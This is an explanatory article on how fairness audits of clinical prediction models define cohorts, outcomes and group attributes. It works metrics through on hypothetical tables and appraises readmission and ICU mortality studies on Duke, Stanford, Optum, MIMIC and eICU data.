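# Defining cohorts, outcomes and sensitive attributes in fairness audits of clinical prediction models

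## What a fairness audit of a clinical model computes

A clinical prediction model is a statistical formula or machine learning program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a disease or medical event. A fairness audit compares the model's performance, or its errors, across groups of patients, usually by race, ethnicity, sex, age or insurance. Auditors mostly work from old records. For patients a hospital has already treated, they look up what the model predicted (or rerun it), look up what happened next, and tabulate the results by group. They must first decide which patients to include, what in the record counts as the outcome, and which group each patient belongs to. Most of the problems in an audit come from these decisions rather than from the arithmetic, which is easy.

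### From record to action

In November 2017, Duke University Health System, which runs three hospitals in North Carolina, began using a typical clinical prediction model. It estimates an inpatient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. Every four hours during the stay, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 using the electronic health record (EHR), which contains a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and demographics. Clinicians and case managers see the score in red, yellow or green on their patient lists. Staff thought they could do extra work for about a quarter of discharges, so the Duke team set the threshold for red at 21 points to catch the top quarter of scores. For high-risk patients, the extra work included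 a clinic visit within seven days, a pharmacist's check of their drugs, and a phone call within 48 hours of going home.

Other models follow the same sequence of inputs, score, threshold and action, though their purpose may differ. Duke's model is prognostic, meaning that it forecasts an event, while a diagnostic model estimates whether a disease is present now. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) analyses UTICalc, which estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. UTICalc recommends taking urine by catheter at a threshold of 2% and, once the urine test is back, antibiotics at a threshold of 5%.

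The index time is the moment at which a model makes its prediction, and only data from before that moment may serve as input. An earlier Duke tool needed information that became available only after discharge, too late for the ward to act. The current model makes a new prediction every four hours, so an evaluator must choose which of a patient's scores to use. Gallagher and colleagues used the highest score from each patient's stay. Using the last score before discharge could give different error rates for the same model.

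### What the database holds

Hospitals keep these data in tables that share identifiers. MIMIC-IV, a public, de-identified database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is a widely used example. It has one identifier for the patient and another for the hospital stay, and *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* explains how the two link the tables. *Transport-based transfer learning on Electronic Health Records* describes the MIMIC databases as having a patient table with date of birth and insurance, an admission table with arrival and discharge times, and a diagnosis table that attaches International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes to each admission. Laboratory results and drug orders are in separate tables, and demographic fields record sex, race and ethnicity.

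Fairness audits of clinical models use data that hospitals collected for other purposes. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe their data as coming from routine clinical practice and stored in archival systems that hospitals did not intend for research. Staff order blood tests to treat patients. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* treats ICD codes as billing codes that researchers must group before they resemble diseases. The data therefore have no results for tests that nobody ordered and no record of diseases in the ICD codes if nobody coded them.

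Many outcomes have no field of their own in the patient record. To label a readmission, an auditor finds the patient's next admission, counts the days since discharge, and applies a rule to decide whether the hospital had planned it. The usual rule comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

### Notation for the gap between record and patient

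The intended outcome, $Y^*$, is the event the auditor wants to know about, and the observed outcome, $Y$, is the label computed from the record. Each equals 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not. At Duke, $Y^*$ is an unplanned return to any hospital, but $Y$ is a return to one of Duke's own three hospitals, because Gallagher and colleagues had no insurance claims to identify returns elsewhere. $Y$ can also measure a different kind of thing from $Y^*$. For example, the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 used health-care cost in place of health need.

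Let $A^*$ be the group a patient would report and $A$ the group in the record. Let $S = 1$ if a patient or admission is in the cohort, the set that remains after applying the inclusion criteria, and $S = 0$ otherwise. In Duke's evaluation, $S = 0$ for patients who died during the stay, moved to another acute hospital or left against medical advice, and for several kinds of admission, such as psychiatric ones.

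The model produces a score $f$ between 0 and 1 and a flag $\hat{Y}$, which equals 1 when the score reaches a threshold.

### The metrics, on 1,000 patients

A hypothetical cohort has 1,000 discharges in two groups. In Group 1, 10% of patients return within 30 days, compared with 20% in Group 2. The model flags about a quarter of all patients.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, flagged | 30 | 40 | 70 |
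| Readmitted, not flagged | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Not readmitted, flagged | 108 | 64 | 172 |
| Not readmitted, not flagged | 432 | 256 | 688 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Four of the usual metrics come straight from these counts.

| Metric | Formula for group $a$ | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, S=1)$ | 138/600 = 23% | 104/400 = 26% |
| True positive rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a, S=1)$ | 30/60 = 50% | 40/80 = 50% |
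| False positive rate | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a, S=1)$ | 108/540 = 20% | 64/320 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a, S=1)$ | 30/138 = 22% | 40/104 = 38% |

Some authors report the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. All four numbers change with the threshold, so a hospital that hires more case managers and lowers its threshold needs a new audit.

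Calibration and AUROC use the score itself. A model is calibrated in group $a$ if, among patients with predicted risk $p$, a fraction $p$ have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid f=p, A=a, S=1) = p$$

Suppose the hypothetical model gives a score of 29% to every patient it flags and 9% to everyone else. Both scores match the return rates in the whole cohort, where 70 of 242 flagged patients and 70 of 758 unflagged patients return. But they overstate the risk in Group 1, where 22% of flagged and 6% of unflagged patients return, and understate it in Group 2, where the rates are 38% and 14%.

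AUROC is the probability that a patient with the outcome has a higher score than a patient without it:

$$\text{AUROC}_a = P\big(f(x^1) > f(x^0)\big)$$

Here $x^1$ is a random patient from group $a$ in the cohort with $Y=1$, and $x^0$ is one with $Y=0$. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.65 in both groups, so an auditor who checked only AUROC would miss the calibration error. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) also caution, in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, that a within-group AUROC ignores how patients in one group rank against patients in another, which matters when all patients compete for the same phone calls.

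### The named criteria

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these quantities to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal shares of patients flagged. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates. Sufficiency requires that patients with the same score have the same outcome rate whatever their group ($Y \perp A \mid f$). For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive values. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration within each group, because a score that is off by the same amount for everybody can still satisfy it.

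The invented model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, and it fails demographic parity and sufficiency. Better modelling would not rescue it, short of perfection. With $\pi_a$ for the outcome rate in group $a$,

$$\text{PPV}_a = \frac{\text{TPR}_a\,\pi_a}{\text{TPR}_a\,\pi_a + \text{FPR}_a\,(1-\pi_a)}$$

When outcome rates differ between groups, the criteria cannot in general all hold at once. If the error rates match but the outcome rate $\pi_a$ differs, the positive predictive values must also differ, unless the model makes no false positives. A perfect model has equal error rates and equal positive predictive values, but it still fails demographic parity because it would flag 10% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2.

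Auditors therefore have to choose among many metrics. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, counted 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers, and only 19 of the metrics were designed for health care. In practice, auditors most often compare error rates. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 studies of bias in EHR-based models and found that 12 used fairness metrics. Nine of those compared error rates, and one looked at calibration.

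*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) audited several readmission models on 10.6 million discharges from Maryland and Florida. One was LACE, a points-based index that flags patients who score 10 or more. In Florida, its AUROC was almost the same for White and Black patients (0.67 and 0.68), but its true positive rate was 29% for White patients and 40% for Black patients, and its false positive rate was 12% and 18%. Observed readmission rates were 13.9% and 17.1%, so these figures imply positive predictive values of about 27% and 32%. LACE missed a larger share of the White patients who were readmitted and falsely flagged a larger share of the Black patients who were not. A reader could conclude that it underserves White patients or that it wastes effort on Black patients.

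Wang and colleagues distrust both conclusions. They note that the Black patients in their data had more chronic illness and longer stays, and suggest that some of the "false" alarms may have been for patients who needed to come back but did not, or whose return the data missed because each state's database leaves out admissions in other states. In the notation above, those patients have $Y = 0$ and $Y^* = 1$. The explanation is plausible, but the discharge records cannot confirm it because they contain only $Y$.

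### How an error in Y, A or S enters the result

Pfohl and colleagues point out that group fairness criteria are computed from a model's predictions, observed outcomes and pre-specified groups, in cohorts that researchers assemble retrospectively. The formulas therefore contain $Y$, $A$ and $S=1$ but not $Y^*$ or $A^*$. The auditor wants something like $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y^*=1, A^*=a)$ among all the patients on whom the hospital uses the model. The invented cohort shows what happens when the recorded data are inadequate. Each row below changes one thing about Group 2 and keeps the model the same.

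| What goes wrong | True positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | False positive rate, Groups 1 and 2 | Positive predictive value, Groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 22%, 38% |
| $Y$: 20 patients return to an outside hospital and the record misses it; the model had flagged 5 | 50%, 58% | 20%, 20% | 22%, 34% |
| $A$: the record puts 100 typical Group 2 patients in Group 1 | 50%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 24%, 38% |
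| $S$: the criteria drop 40 patients who left against advice; 20 return (5 flagged), 20 do not (4 flagged) | 50%, 58% | 20%, 20% | 22%, 37% |

The missing outcomes and the exclusion rule each raise Group 2's measured true positive rate from 50% to 58%, although the model catches half of the readmissions in each group. An auditor cannot tell from the 58% which of the two occurred, or whether either did. Misrecorded group membership moves Group 1's positive predictive value towards Group 2's, so a real gap looks smaller.

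Demographic parity is a partial exception because its formula does not include $Y$, though it still depends on $A$ and $S$. Matos and colleagues recommend metrics of this kind when the outcome labels may encode inequities, such as unequal access to care, that a model should not reinforce. However, demographic parity does not distinguish correct flags from wrong ones.

Even with perfect data, these metrics would describe only a model's predictions, not the care patients receive because of them. Anderson and colleagues compared the first UTICalc, which used race as an input, with a later version that replaced race with the child's history of urinary infections and the duration of the fever. The newer version did significantly better on equal opportunity. But the expected utility of the resulting care, estimated from a decision tree that assigned a cost to each outcome, barely changed, from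 0.9504 to 0.9499. Those utilities rest on simplifying assumptions, so the result is better read as evidence that fairness in predictions and fairness in care can diverge than as a measure of how often they do.

### How rarely published models come with an audit

In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed highly cited papers on risk models from journals with high impact factors, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, although the researchers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better because fairness research was already flourishing when those models appeared.

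Rountree and colleagues' count of zero leaves out papers that compared AUROC across sex or race, which is a partial audit by any reasonable definition. Those papers did not use a fairness metric or discuss what the differences meant. The search also favoured older, much-cited work on two diseases. In a quick PubMed search in January 2025, Rountree and colleagues found five new models whose developers had made fairness metrics a core part of the evaluation.

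Newer counts are zero or slightly above. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies published up to February 2026 and used a less demanding criterion, which a study met by reporting performance by demographic group. Eight studies (6.6%) met it, another eight discussed disparities without breaking down performance, and 105 did neither. *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures*, a review from July 2026, found that none of its 17 studies mentioned methods to address fairness. Even readmission models went without fairness checks for years, although racial disparities in readmission had long been documented. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, researchers had validated LACE and three of its competitors in new hospitals and countries, but no study had compared their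 performance for Black and White patients.

When papers do use race, readers often cannot tell what the variable means. Of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity in the review by Rountree and colleagues, six stated that patients had reported it themselves, two used genetic ancestry instead, and 16 did not describe how it was measured.

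## How one study built audit data from three databases

Pfohl and colleagues are an exception because they wrote down the rules they used to choose patients, label outcomes and assign groups in three databases. They mainly studied what happens when developers penalise a model during training for treating groups unequally, and found that penalties aimed at equal error rates made the model worse for nearly every group. Their baseline is a fairness audit, since they first trained ordinary models without penalties and compared them by race and ethnicity, sex and age.

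Stanford's database holds the records of about three million patients seen at its adult and children's hospitals between 1990 and 2020. Optum's holds insurance claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors send to insurers, for 57 million people in commercial and Medicare Advantage plans between 2007 and 2017. MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, covers about 50,000 intensive care patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Pfohl and colleagues used versions of all three in a shared format, the OMOP Common Data Model, so one program could extract the inputs from each. The definitions still had to differ because the databases contain different data.

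| | Stanford | Optum | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays that qualify | Inpatient stays on at least two calendar dates | Same as Stanford | First intensive care stay, if it lasted 12 hours to 10 days |
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over | 15 to 89 |
| Index time | Start of the admission, counted from emergency department arrival if there was one | Start of the admission | 24 hours after hospital admission |
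| Outcomes | Stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days; death in hospital | Stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days | Intensive care stay over three days; over seven days; death in intensive care; death in hospital |
| Race and ethnicity groups | Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, Other | None | White, Other |
| Patients | 198,644 | 8,074,571 | 26,170 |

With three attributes at Stanford and in MIMIC-III and two in Optum, this gives 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

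### Choosing the stays and the moment of prediction

The two-date rule includes a patient who stays from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. but excludes one who stays from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, used the same Stanford database but took stays longer than 24 hours from January 2010 onwards, which gave 129,633 patients. Either rule can distort error rates by excluding very short stays, which include both the mildest cases and the fastest deaths.

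Both Stanford studies used one randomly chosen qualifying admission per patient, so patients with many admissions do not dominate the results. This also lowers the readmission rate, because those patients account for many of the readmissions.

The 2019 study set the index time at 11:59 p.m. on the night of admission, so the model could use tests and drug orders from the first day. The later study set it at the start of the admission, often when the patient reached the emergency department, so the model had little besides the patient's history. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) again set the index time at admission, using a refreshed copy of the database with 212,140 patients. Its model of hospital death had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the 2019 baseline. The cohorts and models also differ, but the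 extra hours of data probably explain much of the gap.

For MIMIC-III, Pfohl and colleagues followed an existing procedure from *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which published an open-source program that turns the raw database into research tables, with a default cohort of 34,472 patients. Its benchmark tasks use the first 24 hours of data and include only patients with at least 30 hours of it. The six-hour gap is meant to prevent label leakage, where the inputs give away the outcome. For example, if a model uses the first 48 hours of data and a patient dies at hour 48.5, the last entries probably show staff trying desperate treatments. The model would then be predicting a death that staff already expected. Pfohl and colleagues included the same gap by requiring the index time to fall at least six hours before the patient left intensive care.

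Oddly, they counted the 24 hours from hospital admission rather than from the start of intensive care. Taken literally, this means that a patient who moved to intensive care on the fourth day has an index time before the intensive care stay began.

### The same outcome name, different outcomes

Pfohl and colleagues defined readmission as any later admission within 30 days of discharge. Unlike the CMS rule, their definition includes planned readmissions. They used the same definition for both databases, and about 5.0% of Stanford patients and about 8.3% of Optum patients were readmitted.

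The difference is much larger among older patients. At Stanford, 4.6% of patients aged 18 to 29 and 5.5% of those aged 75 to 89 were readmitted. In Optum the figures were 3.5% and 16.8%. Part of this gap may reflect differences in the patients who go to Stanford. But an insurer receives bills from every hospital a member uses, while Stanford's database has only Stanford's own admissions, so older patients who went back to a hospital nearer home would count as not readmitted. If that explains much of the gap, an age audit at Stanford would compare error rates using labels that are least complete for the oldest patients.

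The MIMIC-III cohort excludes intensive care stays longer than ten days, so the outcome "over seven days" covers stays of seven to ten days. Only 5.4% of patients have this outcome. The excluded stays are probably the ones a hospital would most like to predict.

### Making the group variables

Pfohl and colleagues combined race and ethnicity into one variable. They labelled patients Hispanic if the record listed Hispanic ethnicity, and otherwise used the recorded race. The audit therefore counts a Black Hispanic patient as Hispanic and not as Black. The paper describes the underlying categories as self-reported.

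The OMOP format has six top-level race categories: Asian, Black, White, Native American or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, and Other. Pfohl and colleagues decided separately for each database which groups had too few observed outcomes and merged those into "Other". At Stanford, this left the five groups in the table above. In MIMIC-III, it left 18,531 White patients and 7,639 "Other" patients. That "Other" group combines Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, which hides any differences between them.

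Stanford's "Other" is also a mixture. The 2019 study kept "Unknown" as a separate group of 3,593 patients, 7.2% of whom died in hospital, compared with about 2% in every other group. A year later, the list no longer included "Unknown", and the death rate in "Other" had risen from 2.2% to 3.3%. Pooling the two groups from 2019 gives 3.4%, so the patients of unknown race probably ended up in "Other". Missing race may itself be a sign of severe illness, if staff could not ask patients who arrived unconscious.

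Sex was simpler to define because nearly every entry in the OMOP "gender" field, which refers to biological sex, is male or female. Eight Stanford patients and 1,176 Optum patients had some other entry. Pfohl and colleagues left them out of the analysis by sex but kept them in the others. Excluding so few patients does not affect the results for men or women, but it means the audit includes no separate results for the excluded patients.

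### The baseline result at Stanford

The readmission model performed quite differently across the five groups. The last column is the average amount by which the predicted risk exceeded the observed readmission rate.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted within 30 days | AUROC | Risk overstated by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
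| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The calibration errors are small in absolute terms, as Pfohl and colleagues say, but less trivial relative to readmission rates of about 5%. The model overstated risk by roughly an eighth for Asian, Black and "Other" patients and by about 4% for Hispanic and White patients.

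The more striking result is the gap in AUROC, which was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.80 for "Other". This gap is compatible with good calibration. A model that gave every Black patient a risk of 5.8% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because all the patients would have the same score.

The AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients is imprecise. Pfohl and colleagues set aside 10% of patients for testing, including about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted. The usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.75, which includes the 0.71 for White patients. The standard deviations they report do not capture this uncertainty, because they come from ten models tested on the same patients. The gap between Black patients and Asian or Hispanic patients is harder to attribute to chance.

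The choice of outcome changes which racial group has the lowest AUROC. In the 2021 follow-up, the AUROC for hospital death was 0.84 for Asian, Hispanic and "Other" patients, 0.82 for Black patients (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87) and 0.80 for White patients. These figures vary little and are lowest for White patients, whereas the AUROC for readmission was lowest for Black patients. Even for death, calibration was worse for Black patients than for the population as a whole.

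### Questions the other two databases could not answer

Optum has 40 times as many patients as Stanford, more than enough for precise estimates in small groups, but the version Pfohl and colleagues used has no data on race or ethnicity. They could compare patients only by sex and age. This version includes dates of death, but they did not label in-hospital deaths in it. It also covers only people in commercial and Medicare Advantage plans, so no audit on it can compare insured patients with uninsured ones.

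MIMIC-III records race and ethnicity, but Pfohl and colleagues merged the categories, so an auditor can only compare how a model works for White patients and for everyone else. Merging avoided very small groups. In the default MIMIC-Extract cohort, 2,667 of the 34,472 patients are Black. At the same share, the test set would have had about 200 Black patients, of whom perhaps 11 died in intensive care. Pfohl and colleagues also did not label readmissions in MIMIC-III, so they could not check whether the Stanford readmission gap appears in Boston.

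### Other rules for the same Boston patients

Researchers who start from MIMIC-III end up with different sets of patients. For their 2021 follow-up, Pfohl and colleagues switched to the cohort definition from another published benchmark and got 21,139 patients instead of 26,170.

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, built a model that combines structured data with clinical notes and gives more weight to whichever produces more equal error rates. Citing MIMIC-Extract as their guide, they took each patient's first intensive care visit and required at least 30 hours of data, which gave a cohort of 33,721 patients. This cohort includes 12,151 privately insured patients, more than the 11,846 in the entire default MIMIC-Extract cohort, so they cannot have applied all the same rules. They do not mention the ten-day maximum, and dropping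 it would explain why 14.8% of their patients have the long-stay outcome, compared with 5.4% in Pfohl and colleagues' version.

The outcome definitions in FAME are also unclear. Hooman and colleagues label the long-stay task as seven days or more but describe it in the text as a stay of over three days. The long-stay rate of 14.8% fits seven days better, since 32% of Pfohl and colleagues' patients stayed over three days. The "mechanical ventilation" label draws on records of oxygen therapy as well as ventilator settings, and 90% of patients have it.

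FAME's long-stay results look too good. Its AUROC was 1.00, and the gap in error rates between groups was 0.06%. The MIMIC-Extract models, which also used data from the first 24 hours, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76 for predicting stays over seven days. FAME also uses clinical notes, but first-day notes could not show exactly who would still be there a week later. The most likely explanation is that the inputs included information from after the index time, despite the 30-hour rule. If so, the small fairness gap means little, because a model whose inputs reveal the outcome makes almost no errors in any group.

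Unlike Pfohl and colleagues, Hooman and colleagues kept Asian, Black and Hispanic patients separate, which left small groups. They had 670 Asian patients and tested on 20% of the data, so the test set had about 134 Asian patients, of whom about 14 died.

Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, audited synthetic patient records rather than a prediction model. A generative model produces these records to imitate real ones. They took patients aged 18 or over from MIMIC-III and report that they excluded anyone whose race was blank or "Unable to Obtain". Yet 15.22% of patients in their demographics table are listed with race "Unknown".

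The filter may have missed other codes for missing race. Brown University's tabulation of MIMIC-IV lists "Unable to obtain" and "Patient declined to answer" separately, so a rule that removes only one leaves the other. "Other" makes up 15% of the default MIMIC-Extract cohort and 16.4% of FAME's, so MedEqualizer's "Unknown" group may be broader than its name and contain much the same patients. Hispanic patients make up 3.26% of the database by the paper's own description but have no row in the table. The table lists "Other" at 3.53%, which suggests that this group includes them.

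The in-hospital mortality of 40.57% that Salarian and colleagues report also needs caution, because the rate among Pfohl and colleagues' MIMIC-III patients was 9.4%. Salarian and colleagues probably included deaths after discharge, which MIMIC-III also records.

These choices directly affect the study's fairness measure, which compares each group's share of the synthetic records with its share of the real ones. Because "Unknown" is listed as a race, a generative model scores better when it leaves race blank as often as the hospital did.

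## Which patients the inclusion criteria leave out

The MIMIC-III studies ended with different cohorts mainly because they applied different inclusion criteria. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) used a typical set. It kept adults on their first admission to intensive care whose hospital stay exceeded 24 hours and dropped patients with too many missing values, which left 45,153 patients from MIMIC-IV. There are good reasons for such criteria, but they exclude some kinds of patients more than others, and this can change the result of a fairness audit.

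### How selection changes each metric

An auditor measures the true positive rate only among patients in the cohort ($S=1$). That figure is related to the true positive rate among all patients as follows:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a, S=1) = \text{TPR}_a \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, Y=1, A=a)}{P(S=1 \mid Y=1, A=a)}$$

The numerator is the share of correctly flagged patients who enter the cohort, and the denominator is the share of all patients with the outcome who enter. If entry is independent of the flag given outcome and group, the two are equal and the measured true positive rate is correct. The same argument with $Y=0$ applies to the false positive rate. AUROC within a group is also unaffected if entry is independent of the score given outcome and group.

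Positive predictive value and calibration can still shift when inclusion depends on the outcome but not otherwise on the score. Let $k_1$ be the share of a group's patients with the outcome who enter the cohort, and $k_0$ the share of those without it. Among patients with a given score, the odds of the outcome in the cohort are the true odds multiplied by $k_1/k_0$. If the criteria remove a larger share of patients with the outcome than of those without it, a well-calibrated model will seem to overstate risk in the cohort.

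| What entry depends on, within a group | True and false positive rates, AUROC | Positive predictive value | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random entry) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The outcome only | Correct | Shifts | Shifts |
| The score only | Can shift | Can shift | Correct |
| Severity of illness | Can shift | Can shift | Can shift |

*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) presents a method for auditing a model when only a few records have outcome labels. The method assumes that the labelled records are chosen at random, which an auditor can ensure by drawing charts at random for doctors to label. Inclusion criteria rarely select patients at random. Many depend on severity, because sicker patients stay for longer or shorter times, have more tests and come back more often.

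Suppose a model scores patients when they arrive in intensive care, and two groups have 100 deaths each. In Group 1, 10 patients die within 30 hours, compared with 30 in Group 2. In both groups, the model flags 90% of the patients who die within 30 hours and 60% of those who die later.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before 30 hours (flagged) | 10 (9) | 30 (27) |
| Later deaths (flagged) | 90 (54) | 70 (42) |
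| True positive rate, all deaths | 63% | 69% |
| True positive rate after a 30-hour minimum stay | 60% | 60% |

Requiring a minimum stay removes the gap, but it would also hide a worse one. If the model flagged only 30% of the early deaths in Group 2, its true positive rate for the whole group would be 51%, but the rate in the filtered cohort would still be 60% for both groups.

### Being in the database, and being the right age

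Every audit includes only patients who went to a hospital in the database, a criterion that researchers seldom list. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, treat this as selection from a target population, such as everyone in the United States. They assume that entry depends on variables such as income, education and disability and that, given those variables, entry is independent of the patient's other characteristics and outcome. A developer might know the distribution of income and education in the target population from a census, but only the mean and variance of everything else.

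Under these conditions nobody can compute the model's average error in the target population, $R_Q$, but Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit:

$$R_Q \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[\, w \cdot \phi \cdot \ell \,\big]$$

The average is over hospital patients, and $\ell$ is the model's error on one patient. The weight $w$ is larger for patients whose income and education are more common in the population than in the hospital. The factor $\phi$ covers variables whose distribution is unknown, such as disability. It is the probability of the patient's features and outcome at the value of disability that makes them most probable, divided by their probability when disability is ignored. The limit was close to the true error in tests on synthetic data, on simulated selection in a national research database, and on real selection in MIMIC-IV.

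The independence assumption is hard to satisfy because people go to hospital when they are ill, and illness also affects the outcome. To meet it, the developer would have to include whatever illness brought people in among the selection variables. The limit applies to average error, so an auditor would need a separate limit for each group.

A database with many hospitals covers more of the population, but researchers often use only part of it. The eICU Collaborative Research Database holds intensive care records from 208 US hospitals. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a study of fairness across ethnic groups, uses only the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patients each. This provides enough data to train a model for each hospital but leaves out all patients from the smaller ones.

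Lower age limits have a clinical reason, since children have different diseases and different normal vital signs. Upper limits are often there for privacy, because US rules treat ages above 89 as identifying and de-identified databases mask them. An upper limit removes a larger share of White patients. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, an audit of mortality scores in eICU and MIMIC-III, found that Black and Hispanic patients were younger than the others. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) found that among patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV, the median age was 68 for White patients and 64 for the rest. Three quarters of the White patients were 79 or younger, so a limit of 89 probably matters little, but a limit of 75 or 80 would matter more.

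### First stays and frequent users

Researchers often keep only each patient's first intensive care stay, because repeated stays by one person are not independent observations and the same person could end up in both the training and the test data.

In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to MIMIC-IV, which reduced 94,458 intensive care stays to 65,366. Their counts imply that the rule drops about a third of stays under Medicare (the federal insurance mainly for people over 65), a third under Medicaid (the public insurance for people on low incomes) and a quarter of privately insured stays. It drops almost the same share of men's and women's stays (31%).

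The rule also drops 35% of the stays that ended in death, compared with 30% of the others. The difference arises partly because a patient can die only during their last stay, so someone who survives one stay and dies in the next enters the cohort as a survivor. Choosing one stay per patient at random, as Pfohl and colleagues did at Stanford, sometimes keeps the last one.

Excluding frequent users is meant to stop a few people with dozens of admissions from dominating the error counts. There is little direct evidence on how this affects different groups, but the Equiflow counts average about 1.5 intensive care stays per patient for Medicare and Medicaid and 1.3 for private insurance, so excluding patients with many stays would probably remove more publicly insured patients. The rule is an odd choice for a readmission model, because the patients who keep coming back are the ones the programme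 most needs to find.

### Minimum and maximum stays

Requiring a minimum length of stay gives the model enough data and can guard against label leakage, while setting a maximum removes outliers. Whether a patient meets either limit depends on how the stay ended.

In their MIMIC-IV example, Ellen and colleagues dropped patients who stayed in intensive care for less than 12 hours or had no measurement of creatinine, a marker of kidney function. This removed 743 of 4,881 deaths (15%) but about 5% of survivors. By the odds formula, if a model was well calibrated before this step and inclusion did not otherwise depend on its score, about 18% of the remaining patients it gave a 20% risk would die. The step also removed 16% of patients with no insurance recorded, compared with 6% or 7% of those with Medicare, Medicaid or private cover.

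A longer minimum stay removes more patients. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,083 intensive care admissions from 2019 and 2020 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. Among the 1,259 patients who died, a quarter had spent less than 1.4 days in intensive care and another quarter more than 9.3 days. A cohort limited to stays of between 30 hours and ten days could therefore lose nearly half of the deaths. It would also lose many survivors, mostly people who recovered quickly, so the death rate could rise or fall.

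Siddiqui and colleagues also report that length of stay among the patients who died differed across racial groups, and severity may not be the only reason. At the time of death, 24% of Black patients were on dialysis, compared with 15% of White patients, and the difference remained after adjustment for age and severity. Staff had moved a larger share of White than Black patients to comfort care only (74% and 66%), although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Decisions like these affect how long a dying patient stays in intensive care, so the same length-of-stay limits can exclude different shares of deaths in equally ill groups.

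### Enough recorded data and prior visits

A single hospital's record can leave out some of a patient's care, so researchers try to compensate by keeping only patients whose records look complete, for example those with at least one diagnosis, one prescription or one visit a year.

Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, tested 16 such filters in all 65,536 combinations on the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. The filters overlapped heavily. For example, only 35.0% of all patients had a recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one medication. Weber and colleagues also applied the filters to insurance claims for 7 million people, where members with short records had usually received little care rather than having missing data. Most filters selected members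 who were older and more often female, and they could remove large parts of the population whose data had no gaps.

Requiring plenty of data therefore makes sicker patients more likely to be included. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the class anaesthetists had given each patient for overall health. Patients in class 4, who had life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

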